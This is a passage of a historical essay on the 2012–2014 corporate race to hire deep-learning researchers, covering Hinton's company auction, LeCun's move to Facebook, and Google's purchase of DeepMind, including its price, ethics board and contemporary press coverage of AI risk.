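Alan Eustace, who was Google's head of engineering, flew his own plane to Lake Tahoe that week. GQ's version of the extract, Metz (2021), *When A Huge Breakthrough Was Made In Future Of AI Research*, ends with his remark that "It changed the way that I looked at technology". The sentences before it describe how Hinton's idea spread through the industry, so "it" probably means deep learning and not the auction, which makes the remark weak evidence for the same effect.

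Hinton traces the companies' interest in his group to before ImageNet. In 2009 he and his students showed that neural networks could do part of the work of speech recognition a bit better than the best existing technology. The speech groups at IBM, Microsoft and Google then switched to neural networks. When the same approach won at vision, the companies realised that it would work for perception in general. Hinton says they did not yet realise that it would work for language, and that he and his colleagues didn't really either.

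If he is right, the bidders of December 2012 were paying for machines that could recognize images and speech. They were also reacting to technical results, so those results started the chain of events, even if the spending later influenced people who had never heard of ImageNet.

At least one company that saw the results turned the technology down. Hinton recalled in the 2025 conversation that he had offered better speech recognition to Research in Motion, the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry phone, for free, through an intern. The company replied that it wasn't interested in speech recognition. Dean remarked that the BlackBerry had a keyboard.

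Hinton was at the centre of the auction, but it did not make him afraid of AI. He signed the open letter of January 2015, but he told Mitchell that he recognised a huge existential threat only at the beginning of 2023. He told Bartlett that he changed his mind because of a Google program that could explain why a joke was funny, and because he realised that digital systems share information much better than brains do.

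### Facebook and Yann LeCun

Facebook had not bid at Lake Tahoe, and it joined the race more openly. In September 2013, MIT Technology Review's *Facebook launches advanced AI effort to find meaning in your posts* (2013) described a group of eight people who had only recently started work. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, thought deep learning might first be used to choose better updates to show users. The average user could see about 1,500 updates from friends, and Facebook's software already cut these to the 30 to 60 that seemed most important. Deep learning might also help people organise their photos.

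Elliot Turner, whose company rented out deep-learning software, explained the rush to the same magazine. He said a new technique for understanding images or language had typically improved results by a fraction of a percent, while deep learning was improving them by 30% or more in vision and speech. Turner had a commercial interest in deep learning, but his figure is in line with ImageNet, where the Toronto network made about 40% fewer errors than the runner-up.

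Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described the group in grander terms on a call with investors in October. He said its purpose was "to do world-class artificial intelligence research" with everything people had shared on Facebook, and that one goal was to answer people's questions about the world (AFP, *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab*, 2013). In the remarks AFP quoted, he described an ambition but gave no budget or headcount.

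Yann LeCun's hiring is the best documented of the period because he described it himself soon afterward. In an interview published by New York University (NYU), where he was a professor, he told the reporter ML Ball that Facebook had first called him and Bengio for advice on how to get into deep learning. When Schroepfer asked whether he would like to join, LeCun said that he was happy at NYU, worked on things he could not do in industry and did not want to leave New York. He suggested other people. Zuckerberg then called to say he wanted to create a research laboratory, and LeCun refused again. He changed his mind after visiting California, where he found that Zuckerberg had "very, very ambitious goals" and would let him stay in New York and keep his university post part-time.

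Facebook announced LeCun's appointment in December 2013, with sites planned in New York, London and California. The New York office was next door to his department at NYU, where he would still teach and run his own laboratory.

LeCun was speaking on his university's website about his new employer, so he was unlikely to complain about either. His account is still useful because it was early and specific, and because he volunteered that he had turned the job down twice. He did not mention pay. Facebook won him over by making concessions on where and how he would work, which outsiders could not have learned from a price. He stayed for over a decade. Dartmouth's biographical note *Yann LeCun* lists him as founding director of the laboratory until 2017 and as the company's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025.

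In the 2013 interview, LeCun also said he thought web companies were largely interested in useful applications in the short and medium term. Beyond that, he said, Facebook and Google wanted "to build really intelligent machines" to help their users. In his view, Facebook would need to give each person a "digital best friend" that understood their interests and aspirations. But LeCun, who was in charge of Facebook's effort, thought machines as intelligent as people were far away.

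Zuckerberg attended the NIPS conference in person that December. The Conversation's *Facebook turns to machine learning* (2013) listed Google, Amazon, Yahoo, Microsoft, Baidu and the Russian search company Yandex among the other firms there. Alex Rubinsteyn, a bioinformatics researcher, told MIT Technology Review that Zuckerberg had arrived with uniformed guards, and complained in a blog post that the visit had crossed a boundary between academia and Silicon Valley. Rubinsteyn said that status in academia comes from what you know, whereas in Silicon Valley it comes from running a company or being rich, and that people around the rich start to think about getting rich too. He worried about what money would do to research, and did not suggest that the money was a sign that intelligent machines were close.

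Facebook also tried to hire Koray Kavukcuoglu, a main author of the Atari paper, from DeepMind. According to *The Economist*'s 2016 article "Million-Dollar Babies", Facebook reportedly hoped to buy all of DeepMind, but Google acquired it in January 2014.

### Baidu and Microsoft

After losing the auction, Baidu set up an institute for deep learning and, by September 2013, a research laboratory in Silicon Valley, where it could recruit people who would not move to Beijing. In May 2014 it hired Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, to lead its AI research. Four months earlier, MIT Technology Review had named Ng among the academics whom Google had recruited full-time or part-time. Ng was thus reported as a hire for both companies, although he left academia only once, so adding up announcements of famous hires counts some people twice.

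Ng told The Economist that companies attracted researchers with a great deal of computing power and large sets of data. Norvig recalled that Google had made a similar appeal to Hinton by asking whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. Salaries and purchase prices were therefore only part of what companies spent to attract these researchers. The computers may have mattered as much as the pay, but the press had no figure for their cost to put in headlines.

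Microsoft made no purchase as famous as Google's, but it reported some of the fastest growth in deep-learning staff. In Businessweek's *The Race to Buy the Human Brains Behind Deep Learning Machines* (2014), Peter Lee of Microsoft Research said that the company had gone from four full-time deep-learning experts to 70 in three years and would have hired more if more candidates had been available.

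The growth in Lee's count began around the start of 2011, almost two years before the auction that Metz calls a "starting gun". That fits Hinton's account of speech recognition and suggests that Microsoft was following its own research results rather than reacting to Google's spending. The 70 experts Lee counted were not necessarily all new employees. If whole speech groups switched to neural networks, as Hinton says, some may have been existing staff who had learned the new methods.

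Yahoo and Twitter made smaller purchases. By 2015, according to the data firm Quid, technology companies were spending about $8.5 billion a year on AI deals, four times as much as in 2010. The Economist first published that figure without making clear what it covered, then added a correction explaining that it excluded research and hiring. Throughout this period, hiring is harder to track than acquisitions because expanding a payroll from four people to 70 does not produce a single large figure, even if it shows a more lasting commitment.

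### The price of a researcher

The usual explanation for these prices is Bengio's estimate, made in January 2014, that the world had about 50 deep-learning experts. By Lee's figure, from the same month, Microsoft alone employed more than that, so the two estimates conflict if both men meant the same thing by "expert". Bengio was probably thinking of people who could lead new research, and Lee of people who could use the methods well. Neither number comes from a systematic count, and much of the scarcity in Bengio's estimate comes from his strict definition.

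Established scientists could also learn the methods faster than the estimate suggests. Andrew Zisserman, a leading vision researcher at Oxford, had been among the strongest critics of Hinton's approach. Hinton told Mitchell that Zisserman saw the ImageNet result, accepted that he had been wrong and switched to neural networks. After about a year, Zisserman's group was building better networks than Hinton's. Part of what Google bought for $44 million was therefore a technical lead that a good academic group could overtake that quickly. Google also got people who could attract and train others, and that advantage may have lasted longer.

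Prices per head depend heavily on whom one counts:

| Payment | People counted | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's first offer to Hinton's group, $12 million | 3, for a few years' work | $4 million |
| Google's purchase of DNNresearch, $44 million | 3 | $14.7 million |
| Google's purchase of DeepMind, at the low estimate of $400 million | About 12 deep-learning experts | $33 million |
| The same purchase | About 50 staff | $8 million |

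Between December 2012 and January 2014, the price per expert more than doubled by one count but nearly halved by the other. The DeepMind figures also depend on a reported price, which The Economist later gave as a rumoured $600 million.

Google may have paid less than $14.7 million for each member of Hinton's group, since its $44 million may also have bought useful technology. Hinton told Mitchell that the company's only function was an acqui-hire, but he told Bartlett that Google had acquired the image-recognition technology "and some other technology." The increase from Baidu's $12 million to Google's $44 million had at least two causes, competition between bidders and the change from hiring employees to buying a company, so not all of it should be read as a sign that companies had become more confident in deep learning.

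Lee's comparison with American football changed slightly as it spread. Businessweek quoted him saying that a "top, world-class" expert had cost about the same the previous year as a top quarterback prospect in the National Football League (NFL). MIT Technology Review, citing that article, wrote that deep-learning experts commanded the same "seven-figure salaries" as some first-year NFL quarterbacks. In the Businessweek quotation, Lee referred to cost, which could include a signing payment or a share of an acquisition, and only to the very best people. MIT Technology Review's version makes it sound as though any competent specialist earned millions. Lee was also competing for these people himself, and an executive who complains about the cost of staff may be trying to justify a bigger budget to his own company.

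Bengio, the only one of the three scientists most closely associated with deep learning who stayed in academia full-time, said he "just didn't think earning 10 times more" would make him happier. Ten times a professor's salary is a seven-figure sum, so his remark roughly agrees with Lee's, at least for the most famous people in the field. Neither remark is much evidence of what ordinary members of a company's deep-learning group earned.

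The prices also depended partly on what the sellers wanted. Hinton ended an auction while bids were still rising, LeCun bargained over location, and Bengio declined to sell. If all three had tried to get as much money as possible, the companies would probably have paid more with the same beliefs about AI.

### How many academics moved

The Economist pointed out in 2016 that nobody kept a reliable count of academics who joined technology companies, so it relied on indirect signs. The share of deep-learning papers with at least one author from a company had risen sharply. Attendance at NIPS had tripled since 2010, to 3,800 in 2015, which implies nearly 1,300 attendees in 2010. Hinton recalled addressing about a thousand people there in 2009, which fits that figure well. By 2015, according to The Economist, researchers went to the conference to learn, be seen and meet bosses looking for talent.

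Neither corporate authorship nor conference attendance shows how many researchers moved to companies. A paper can gain a corporate author because a professor left for Google, because a professor worked with a former student there, or because a company let its existing engineers publish. Attendance grew partly because companies sent more of their own employees.

In 2015, after promising to fund research at a Carnegie Mellon University robotics centre, the taxi company Uber hired 40 of the centre's 140 staff. This was the most dramatic single case, but it came after the talent race of 2013 and 2014 and in a neighbouring field, so using it to describe that race makes the race look larger than it was. In those years, companies hired small numbers of very well-known people. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, told The Economist that companies were also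 trying to hire his graduate students before they finished their degrees. Such students seldom made the news, but losing them leaves a university with fewer people to teach the next group.

Many of the researchers who moved also kept ties to their universities. Hinton went on teaching part-time at Toronto, and LeCun kept his students at NYU. LeCun said that the Facebook laboratory was attracting students and researchers who had previously hesitated to come to the university. Companies realised that they would soon run out of people to recruit and began to give Bengio grants to train students. In 2014 he planned to increase his number of graduate students from four to 15. Because students take several years to train, the grants were a sign that companies expected the demand for deep learning to last.

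## Google's purchase of DeepMind

DeepMind's founders and investors gave up control of the company on Friday 24 January 2014. *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*, an entry in Britain's official register, Companies House, shows that the three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, left the board that day, along with two investors, Jaan Tallinn and Luke Nosek. New directors joined immediately, one of them listed at the address of Google's headquarters. *Google to Buy Artificial Intelligence Startup DeepMind for $400M* (Gannes, 2014), published on the technology site Re/code, broke the news on Sunday 26 January. Google confirmed the deal when Re/code inquired, but would not give the price.

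*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of DeepMind, gives the fullest account of the events before the purchase. Mallaby spent over thirty hours with Hassabis and also spoke to Geoffrey Hinton and to Suleyman, who has since fallen out with Hassabis. The book is detailed, but much of it relies on twelve-year-old memories, and Hassabis still leads AI research at Google. His account of why he chose Google should therefore be treated more cautiously than the dates.

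### The buyers

DeepMind had trouble staying independent. *Book review*, an essay on Mallaby's book on the forum LessWrong, recounts that Peter Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in the idea. By late 2012 he had ruled out investing more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "mainstream" a bizarre word for 2012, but it makes more sense given the Lake Tahoe auction that December. Thiel was judging an investment, so his withdrawal doesn't indicate that he thought less of AI. It does show that a rising price can put off well-informed people as well as attract them.

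DeepMind had raised more than $50 million and had at least 50 people to pay, according to ETCentric's trade-news digest *Deep Learning* (2014). Hassabis disliked spending time raising money. He was not enthusiastic about joining Google either, but he wanted to do science, and a rich owner would let him.

Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, approached DeepMind in June 2013. Elon Musk may have accidentally prompted this when he bragged to Page about his investment in DeepMind. The LessWrong reviewer thinks the boast possibly played an important part in Google's decision to buy. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reported in the week of the sale that Page had led the deal himself, so the evidence for his role does not rest on later memories alone. His approach came three months after Google bought Hinton's company and six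 months before DeepMind published its Atari paper, so the published paper cannot have prompted it, though an earlier private demonstration could have.

According to Mallaby, Facebook offered more money for DeepMind than Google did. The talks between Facebook and DeepMind are well attested. ETCentric's January 2014 digest mentions serious talks late in 2013, and Mikio Braun had heard the same at that December's workshop. Hassabis said he refused because, when he talked with Mark Zuckerberg, he found that Zuckerberg did not see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Facebook's agreement in March 2014 to pay $2 billion for Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, fits this account.

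If Hassabis remembers this correctly, Facebook offered the most for DeepMind even though it expected less of AI than Google did. This suggests that the size of a bid is a poor measure of belief in transformative AI. Facebook could bid high because it was rich, was late to the field, and stood to benefit from keeping DeepMind away from Google. The identity of the winner may be more informative than the sum, since Hassabis chose partly on how seriously each buyer took AI. But the story also flatters him, because in it he turns down money on principle. The LessWrong review gives a more practical main reason for his choice, that Google could credibly promise enough computing power.

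Musk made a rival bid in early 2014, allegedly to safeguard DeepMind for humanity. The sale closed on 24 January, so he must have bid in the last weeks of the negotiations. He would have struggled to raise the money without Thiel. Accounts conflict over whether he or Google offered DeepMind more independence. The timing of his bid matters to the question of what made AI risk credible, because he made it before newspapers reported what Google paid, and those reports therefore cannot have prompted whatever fears he had about DeepMind at the time.

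### The inspection of the Atari code

In December 2013, before Google committed to the purchase, Jeff Dean inspected the code of DeepMind's Atari program. Dean was among the few people at any company who could judge it quickly, because he had helped build Google's own neural-network software.

Readers of the paper that came out the same month had to take much of it on trust. Someone with the code could check for the usual weaknesses in such a result: hand-written rules for a particular game, information from inside the game that a human player would not have, or a learning procedure that works only after careful tuning for each task. They could also see how well the team wrote software, which mattered to a company that planned to employ them. But Dean could not tell from code that had learned Breakout whether the method would one day lead to general intelligence.

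Google bought DeepMind after the inspection, so Dean presumably found nothing bad enough to stop the purchase. In one respect, the purchase is better evidence of DeepMind's value than an ordinary takeover would be, because a bidder who has inspected a company is less likely to overestimate its value and overpay.

It also means that the purchase was indirect evidence about the technical result. A first-rate engineer had checked the Atari program before Google bought DeepMind and had not been put off, though outsiders who heard about the purchase in January didn't know this.

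### The price

According to Mallaby, Google's negotiator began by counting the DeepMind scientists worth buying. There were 30 to 40, which at about $10 million each came to $300–400 million. This was less per person than the $14.7 million Google had paid for Hinton and his two students ten months earlier, as one would expect for a larger and less famous group. DeepMind asked for roughly twice Google's figure. The price usually given today is $650 million, or $16–22 million per scientist.

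Google was paying for scarce staff. The negotiator's calculation had no separate item for the Atari program or for the chance that DeepMind would build general AI. The program presumably mattered because it showed that the staff were good.

The final figure still exceeded the negotiator's valuation by $250–350 million, and one could read that difference as the price of a small chance of something enormous. Suppose, purely for illustration, that general AI would be worth $1 trillion to the company that owned it. A buyer who paid an extra $300 million for that prospect alone would be acting on a probability of

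$$\frac{300\ \text{million}}{1\ \text{trillion}} = 0.03\%$$

or about one in 3,300. So even if the whole premium were a bet on general AI, it would not imply that Google thought general AI likely. And the premium has an easier explanation. DeepMind had another rich buyer, Facebook, with a better offer, and a seller in that position can usually get more than the first valuation.

Hassabis received $136 million from the sale, according to *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026), a Spectator review of Mallaby's book. That is about a fifth of $650 million.

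Press reports in 2014 mostly gave lower prices. Re/code gave $400 million without disclosing its source, as Oreskovic and Roumeliotis (2014) pointed out in *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind*. A second report put the price above $500 million, and Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* (2014) used that figure. AFP gave the range between the two. By October, the reported price was $643 million in Tobe's (2014) *Google adding to UK DeepMind Acquisition*, which covered Google's purchase of two more small companies to join DeepMind.

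| Date | Source | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2014 | Gannes | $400 million |
| 27 January 2014 | AFP | $400–500 million |
| 27 January 2014 | Mobile Marketing Magazine | Over $500 million |
| 24 October 2014 | Tobe | $643 million |
| 2016 | The Economist | $600 million (rumoured) |
| 2026 | Knowles | $650 million |

Part of the spread in reported prices may come from confusing dollars with pounds. Mobile Marketing Magazine converted $500 million to £302 million, and at that rate £400 million is about $660 million. By October the pound had fallen to around $1.61, which made £400 million almost exactly Tobe's $643 million. Anyone who mistakenly wrote $400 million as £400 million and then converted it to dollars would have turned the lowest figure into nearly the highest. But this mistake can't explain the whole spread if Mallaby is right that DeepMind asked for around double the negotiator's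 $300–400 million.

Google's *Form 10-Q* (2014), the company's report to its regulator on the first quarter of the year, allows a better check, although it does not name DeepMind. Excluding Nest, Google spent about $483 million in cash on all the acquisitions and purchases of intangible assets it completed that quarter. The report divides this sum into $50 million of cash that came with the companies, $33 million of intangible assets such as patents, and $404 million of goodwill, less $4 million of net liabilities. Those amounts add up to $483 million, so the purchases cannot have included a further payment in Google's shares.

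A sale that closed on 24 January falls in that quarter, so the purchase price Google recorded for DeepMind must have been below $483 million. That fits Re/code's figure of $400 million but none of the higher figures.

The higher figures may still be correct as totals. Under American accounting rules, money that a buyer promises to employees on condition that they stay counts as pay, and the buyer spreads it over later years. If Google's full commitment was $650 million, at least $167 million of it must have taken this form or a similar one. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it would make both the first press report and the later histories roughly correct. Conditional payments would also make sense in a purchase made to acquire staff, who could otherwise have collected their money and left.

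Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that a buyer cannot assign to anything it can list separately, and it includes the value of a trained workforce. It made up 93% of what Google paid for its smaller acquisitions that quarter, excluding the cash they held. This high share does not by itself show that Google was paying mainly for staff, because goodwill also made up about 90% for Nest, which already had products on sale.

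The number of staff is also uncertain. ETCentric reported at least 50, while Cult of Mac reported around 75 in December 2013. With 75 employees, the price per employee was $5.3 million on the lowest estimate of the purchase price and $8.7 million on the highest. At $650 million, the dozen deep-learning experts Bengio mentioned would have cost $54 million each. A writer could make the talent race look reasonable or crazy by choosing among these figures for the same deal.

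### The safety terms

DeepMind also wanted non-financial conditions. Google agreed to ban military use of DeepMind's technology and to set up an ethics and safety board to oversee it. Suleyman was the DeepMind leader most eager to have the board.

Google's negotiator thought these terms were costly. Google would own the technology, pay the staff and cover the losses, but unlike most buyers, it would have to give other people a say in how it used the results. The ban could also shut it out of contracts with governments, which are large customers.

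The military ban and the safety board are not equally good evidence of what Google believed about transformative AI. The ban could matter immediately, because a program that recognises objects in photographs is useful to an army whether or not machines ever match people in general ability. A company could accept or resent the ban without having any opinion on transformative AI. The board's work would matter mainly if DeepMind built something dangerous. A buyer who was sure this would never happen could readily agree to the board, expecting it to have little to do, while a buyer who thought it might happen had more reason to worry about giving up control. So Google's acceptance does not prove much by itself. Google may simply have offered these terms in place of some of the money Facebook was prepared to pay.

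According to Mallaby, people at Google discussed the possibility of losing control of AI while they were working on the deal, and Google's finance chief compared the technology with atomic energy. Atomic energy is a very valuable source of power, but it can also be used in weapons, which is why states regulate it. The comparison suggests that the finance chief expected DeepMind to do more than improve photo search.

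This happened before the well-known public warnings of late 2014. It is some of the best evidence for a connection between spending and belief, because the spending explanation is about people like a finance chief, who are senior, practical, and not qualified to judge a paper on reinforcement learning. The subject came to such a person's attention only because of a purchase worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

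Google's executives heard about the danger of AI from the people whose company they were buying. They could hardly have learned about it from the price, since they were setting it themselves. Legg had received a prize from the Singularity Institute before DeepMind existed, and Tallinn, one of the main funders of work on AI risk, sat on DeepMind's board until the sale closed. The deal brought them into private contact with Google's management and gave Google a commercial reason to listen to them.

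Not everyone at Google became worried. Page held that it was "speciesist", or unfairly biased toward one's own species, to mind if AI replaced humanity. Musk reacted strongly against this. A reader's comment under the LessWrong review places the exchange late at night at a party, after drinking, so one should not treat it as a considered statement of company policy. Still, it suggests that Page, who led the purchase, took transformative AI seriously and did not regard it as a threat. It would therefore be wrong to infer from Google's spending that he feared powerful machines, though he may have expected them.

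### What became of the board

Hassabis hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by gathering the best developers in a single team, an idea that people at DeepMind sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. With no competitor close behind, such a team could slow down when it needed to. An ethics and safety board fit that plan because it would give influential outsiders a reason to trust the leading laboratory, and so less reason to start another one.

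The board, which was meant to keep DeepMind safe, met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk, who had lost the bidding for DeepMind, hosted the meeting, where he and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, heard DeepMind's plans. In December, Musk and others announced OpenAI, with Hoffman among its backers. Hassabis was angry. *Book review* quotes a passage in which Mallaby writes that the two men were invited to the meeting in good faith and then "used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis.

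That is Hassabis's account. Musk had distrusted Google's control of DeepMind since his own bid failed, and a presentation of DeepMind's progress could have sincerely alarmed him or helped him scheme. In either case, the plan for a single team was over, and the board could not continue as its designers had intended. Outside overseers need to see confidential plans, and DeepMind could not keep showing its plans to people who were financing a competitor.

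The LessWrong reviewer partly blames Suleyman, who in the reviewer's opinion lacked the political skill to make such a board effective. A deeper weakness was that the founders had less leverage after the sale. From January 2014 Google owned DeepMind outright, and the founders had given up their seats on the company's board of directors. They could remind Google of its promises, but they could no longer turn to another buyer if Google lost interest in keeping them.

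The board's failure makes it weaker evidence that Google was deeply worried about losing control of AI, though it does not show that Google was insincere when it agreed to the board. A company with that worry would have had much more reason to protect the board, or replace it with something as strong, whatever Musk did, than a company that had agreed mainly to win the deal.

### The result and the price together

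Google bought DeepMind after an inspection of the most striking program of the year, so any effect the price later had on people's beliefs was also an indirect effect of the program. The sale would otherwise be the best case for the spending explanation, because it was the talent race's most famous deal and its buyers talked about danger.

The point can be put more exactly. Let $H$ be the claim that transformative AI is coming within decades, $R$ the Atari result and $E$ the purchase. Suppose that Google learned about $H$ only by looking at $R$, and that everything else that moved the price, such as Facebook's interest or the shortage of experts, had no bearing on $H$. Then

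$$P(H \mid R, E) = P(H \mid R)$$

which means that a person who already understood the result should not have changed their mind at all on hearing of the purchase. Braun, who accepted the price without changing his view of how near real AI was, came close to this ideal reader.

The equation is only approximately true of real people. Dean saw code that nobody outside could see, so the purchase provided a little information beyond the paper. Most influential people had never heard of the Atari program and could not have evaluated the result themselves, so they relied on Google's decision to buy the company. Knowles, writing in 2026, still describes DeepMind as "having not done anything of note" when Google bought it, though a machine-learning researcher would disagree. If an educated writer who had just read a whole book about the company could pass over the result and remember the $650 million,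 many executives and donors probably did the same in 2014.

The price of an acquisition also attracts attention largely for reasons other than its size, because it is a round number attached to a named company and a date. Google reported spending $509 million more on research and development in the first quarter of 2014 than in the same quarter of 2013. That increase was larger than the price Re/code reported for DeepMind, but it appeared as one line in an accounts table and was spread over thousands of engineers.

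Google might have bought DeepMind without the Atari program, though at a lower price, since it approached the company in June, well before publication, and its negotiator counted scientists. It seems less likely that Google would have paid $650 million, or accepted an oversight board, for a team whose one notable program had failed Dean's inspection. If DeepMind had instead found the money to stay independent, the Atari paper would still have appeared in December 2013, and researchers would have admired it. Tallinn and Musk would have known about it as investors. But Google's finance chief would have had no reason to think about atomic energy, and editors would have had much less reason to write about the paper.

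This comparison favours a combined explanation, in which Google would not have paid that price without the result, and the deal introduced the subject to people whom the result would not have reached. The comparison doesn't show that those people came to believe anything new. Musk, Thiel, Tallinn and Nosek are best placed to say what changed their minds, but they are the least useful for testing the effect of the price because they had all invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. Any effect of the price itself has to appear among people who had no such connection, and who learned from the same short news reports in the last week of January 2014 that DeepMind existed and that Google had paid a fortune for it.

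## What newspapers and magazines reported at the time

In January 2014, people without contacts at Google or DeepMind learned about the talent race from the press. Reporters knew which famous scientists had changed employers and roughly what Google had paid for DeepMind, but they did not yet know about the auction at Lake Tahoe or most of the negotiations in London.

### Public and secret facts

Google's purchase of Hinton's company was public knowledge. When Facebook hired LeCun in December 2013, The Conversation reported that Hinton's team had taken a significant step in understanding images and that Google had quickly bought the company they set up to exploit it. People could already search their photos on Google+, the company's social network, for bicycles, dogs and sunsets. Metz appears to have been the first to publish the price, $44 million, and the names of all four bidders, but not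 until March 2021. Almost five years after the sale, *The AI superstars at Google, Facebook, Apple* (Onstad, 2018), a long profile of Hinton, still described the move as Jeff Dean recruiting him to join Google part-time.

This secrecy made the race look more sudden than it was. Braun wrote in the week of the DeepMind sale that companies had already invested heavily in the field, "although not in this price range". He was right about the totals, but Google had already paid more per person for Hinton's group than its negotiator first offered to value DeepMind's scientists at. Companies had started paying very high prices for researchers more than a year earlier, but the public had not seen any of them. Such prices therefore could not have influenced outsiders before 26 January 2014.

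The next day, The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind for £400m* (2014) reported the sale, Larry Page's part in it, Facebook's failed attempt to buy the company and the planned ethics board. Citing Forbes, it dated Facebook's attempt to December 2012, which is probably a year too early, since other accounts put the talks in late 2013.

The Guardian also reported a higher price than the American press. After a correction that afternoon, its article gave the price as £400 million, or $650 million. *Don't be evil, genius*, The Economist's article on the sale, converted the same £400 million to $660 million. The figure historians now use was therefore in print within a day or so of the first report, and British readers saw a sum about 60% larger than the $400 million in Re/code. The Guardian wrote that it "understands" the price was £400 million, which suggests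 it had its own source. This is slight evidence against the theory that someone confused pounds with dollars, although a newspaper correcting a price in a hurry could easily have made that mistake.

| Fact | When outsiders could read it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Google's purchase of DNNresearch | March 2013 | University of Toronto's announcement, without a price |
| LeCun's move to Facebook | December 2013 | Facebook's announcement |
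| Google's purchase of DeepMind, for a reported $400–660 million | From 26 January 2014 | Gannes, then The Guardian and others |
| Facebook's interest in DeepMind | By 27 January 2014 | The Guardian, citing Forbes |
| The ethics board | By 27 January 2014 | The Guardian, citing The Information |
| The auction of DNNresearch, its bidders and the $44 million | March 2021 | Metz |
| Musk's bid for DeepMind, the ban on military use, Dean's inspection of the code | Not in The Guardian's or The Economist's article on the sale | Mallaby's book of 2026 has a full account |

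Business reports listed Musk among DeepMind's investors, along with Tallinn and Thiel's Founders Fund, but readers could not tell from them that he had just tried to buy the company.

### A race for better products

On 9 January, more than two weeks before the DeepMind sale, Nature published *The Learning Machines* (Jones, 2014), a three-page feature on deep learning. Scientists in other fields could read in it about the revival of neural networks, so if some of them began to take AI more seriously that month, either the feature or the price paid for DeepMind could have influenced them.

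Reporters who covered the hiring mostly described a contest for customers. They saw a danger that companies would know too much about people. Popular Science's *How Facebook’s New Machine Brain Will Learn All About You* explained LeCun's appointment by pointing to the 350 million photos that users uploaded every day. It warned that the new laboratory might end up "knowing more about your social life than you do."

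Fortune's article on the DeepMind sale is a good test of the spending explanation because it gave business readers both the price and the technical result. In *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, Kopytoff (2014) reported a price of $400–500 million and correctly described the program in the Atari paper, which learned seven games without instructions for any of them. He concluded from this that Google wanted to guess whether a person was looking for hockey scores or new Ugg boots. The headline's "arms race" was between internet companies, and an analyst, Jan Dawson, told him it was "all about staying ahead of the competition."

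Kopytoff's worry about AI was privacy. He imagined people wearing Google Glass, the company's computerised spectacles, and identifying every stranger on the street. He also imagined Google working out that someone was seriously ill and suggesting drugs on their computer, which would reveal the illness to anyone who borrowed it. Dawson, also referring to privacy, said AI "can be really scary when it crosses the line". The article, published on 5 February, did not mention the ethics board, which The Guardian had reported nine days earlier.

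In May, *Get smart* (2014), a San Jose Mercury News article that also used the term "arms race", reported IBM's spending of more than $1 billion on Watson, its question-answering computer, and Zuckerberg's personal investment in Vicarious, a start-up working on image recognition. Raj Singh, who ran a company that made a calendar app, said every venture capital firm he knew had invested in AI, robotics or something related in the previous 18 months. In March, Larry Page had shown a conference audience how DeepMind's program learned to play games. According to the article, all this was leading to something like a more businesslike version of the talking operating system in the film *Her*.

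The article gave DeepMind's price but left out its ethics board. Its one sentence on danger came from Abdel-rahman Mohamed, a speech researcher at Toronto, who acknowledged that an artificial brain that knows a person's habits can be "a scary notion", and said companies must consider ethics and privacy. Stephen Hawking had warned about the risks of AI in a newspaper article only days earlier. Even so, the reporter spent several pages on the race, with the sums in full, and saw nothing in it but better products and some awkward questions about personal data. An outsider looking only at the spending should have reached much the same conclusion.

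### From the price to "a true AI"

One journalist went further, in an article that MIT Technology Review published on 29 January. It opens with the question of how much a dozen deep-learning researchers are worth and the answer, "Apparently, more than $400 million." Most of it is about recruitment, but towards the end it covers the Atari program, its possible uses in search engines and in robots that move through the human world, and Google's recent purchases of companies that made humanoid robots.

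The article then moves from spending to transformative AI. It says companies "certainly" expected a powerful edge for their money, so "perhaps it's even time to wonder" who would be the first to own a true AI.

The first half of this is reasonable, but the second half doesn't follow, because a better search engine is also a powerful edge. The writer seems to have noticed, since "certainly" becomes "perhaps" and the writer apologizes that the idea may sound like a movie plot. The leap to "a true AI" also rests on more than the money. The article has just described a program that taught itself Breakout and a company that was buying humanoid robots, and these make such an AI easier to imagine than any sum of money does. The leap doesn't rest on the ethics board or any warning from DeepMind's founders, because the article mentions neither.

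The danger in the passage is a company with too much power, rather than people losing control of a machine. The passage even assumes that the owner of a true AI could direct it. A reader who found it convincing would have been more inclined to believe in transformative AI, but no more inclined to believe in AI risk.

Bengio's reassurance ends the article. He was the only expert whom the magazine quoted on the inference, and he rejected it.

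### The ethics board and Shane Legg's warning

The ethics board brought the fear of losing control into business news much more directly than the price did. The Information, a technology news site, reported it first, from unnamed sources. Google confirmed the purchase and refused to say more, so reporters had to guess what the board was for, and their guesses differed:

- The Guardian wrote that the board would ensure that nobody abused the technology, which is a worry about misuse.
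- According to *Don’t be evil, genius*, it would consider the appropriate use of machine learning in Google's products.
- Bosker (2014), in *Google's New A.I. Ethics Board Might Save Humanity From Extinction*, a Huffington Post article of 29 January, described a safety and ethics board that would see to it that the technology "is developed safely".

AFP's wire report of 27 January, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, mentioned neither an ethics board nor any danger from AI. Many readers probably learned nothing more about the deal.

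Bosker and The Economist both cited a 2011 interview that Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder, gave to Alexander Kruel for the forum LessWrong. Legg said that human extinction would probably occur eventually, that technology would likely play a part, and that AI was the "number 1 risk for this century". Bosker quoted him, while The Economist paraphrased him in a sentence about AI "running amok", just after a warning that machine learning would threaten white-collar jobs. The Guardian, Fortune and MIT Technology Review did not mention Legg's warning, though The Guardian named him as a founder of DeepMind.

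Legg's words had been online since 2011, but they became news in January 2014 because he now worked for Google. This is some of the best evidence that the talent race made AI risk more respectable, since the claim and the arguments for it had not changed, but The Economist now reported the claim on its business pages, where executives and officials would see it.

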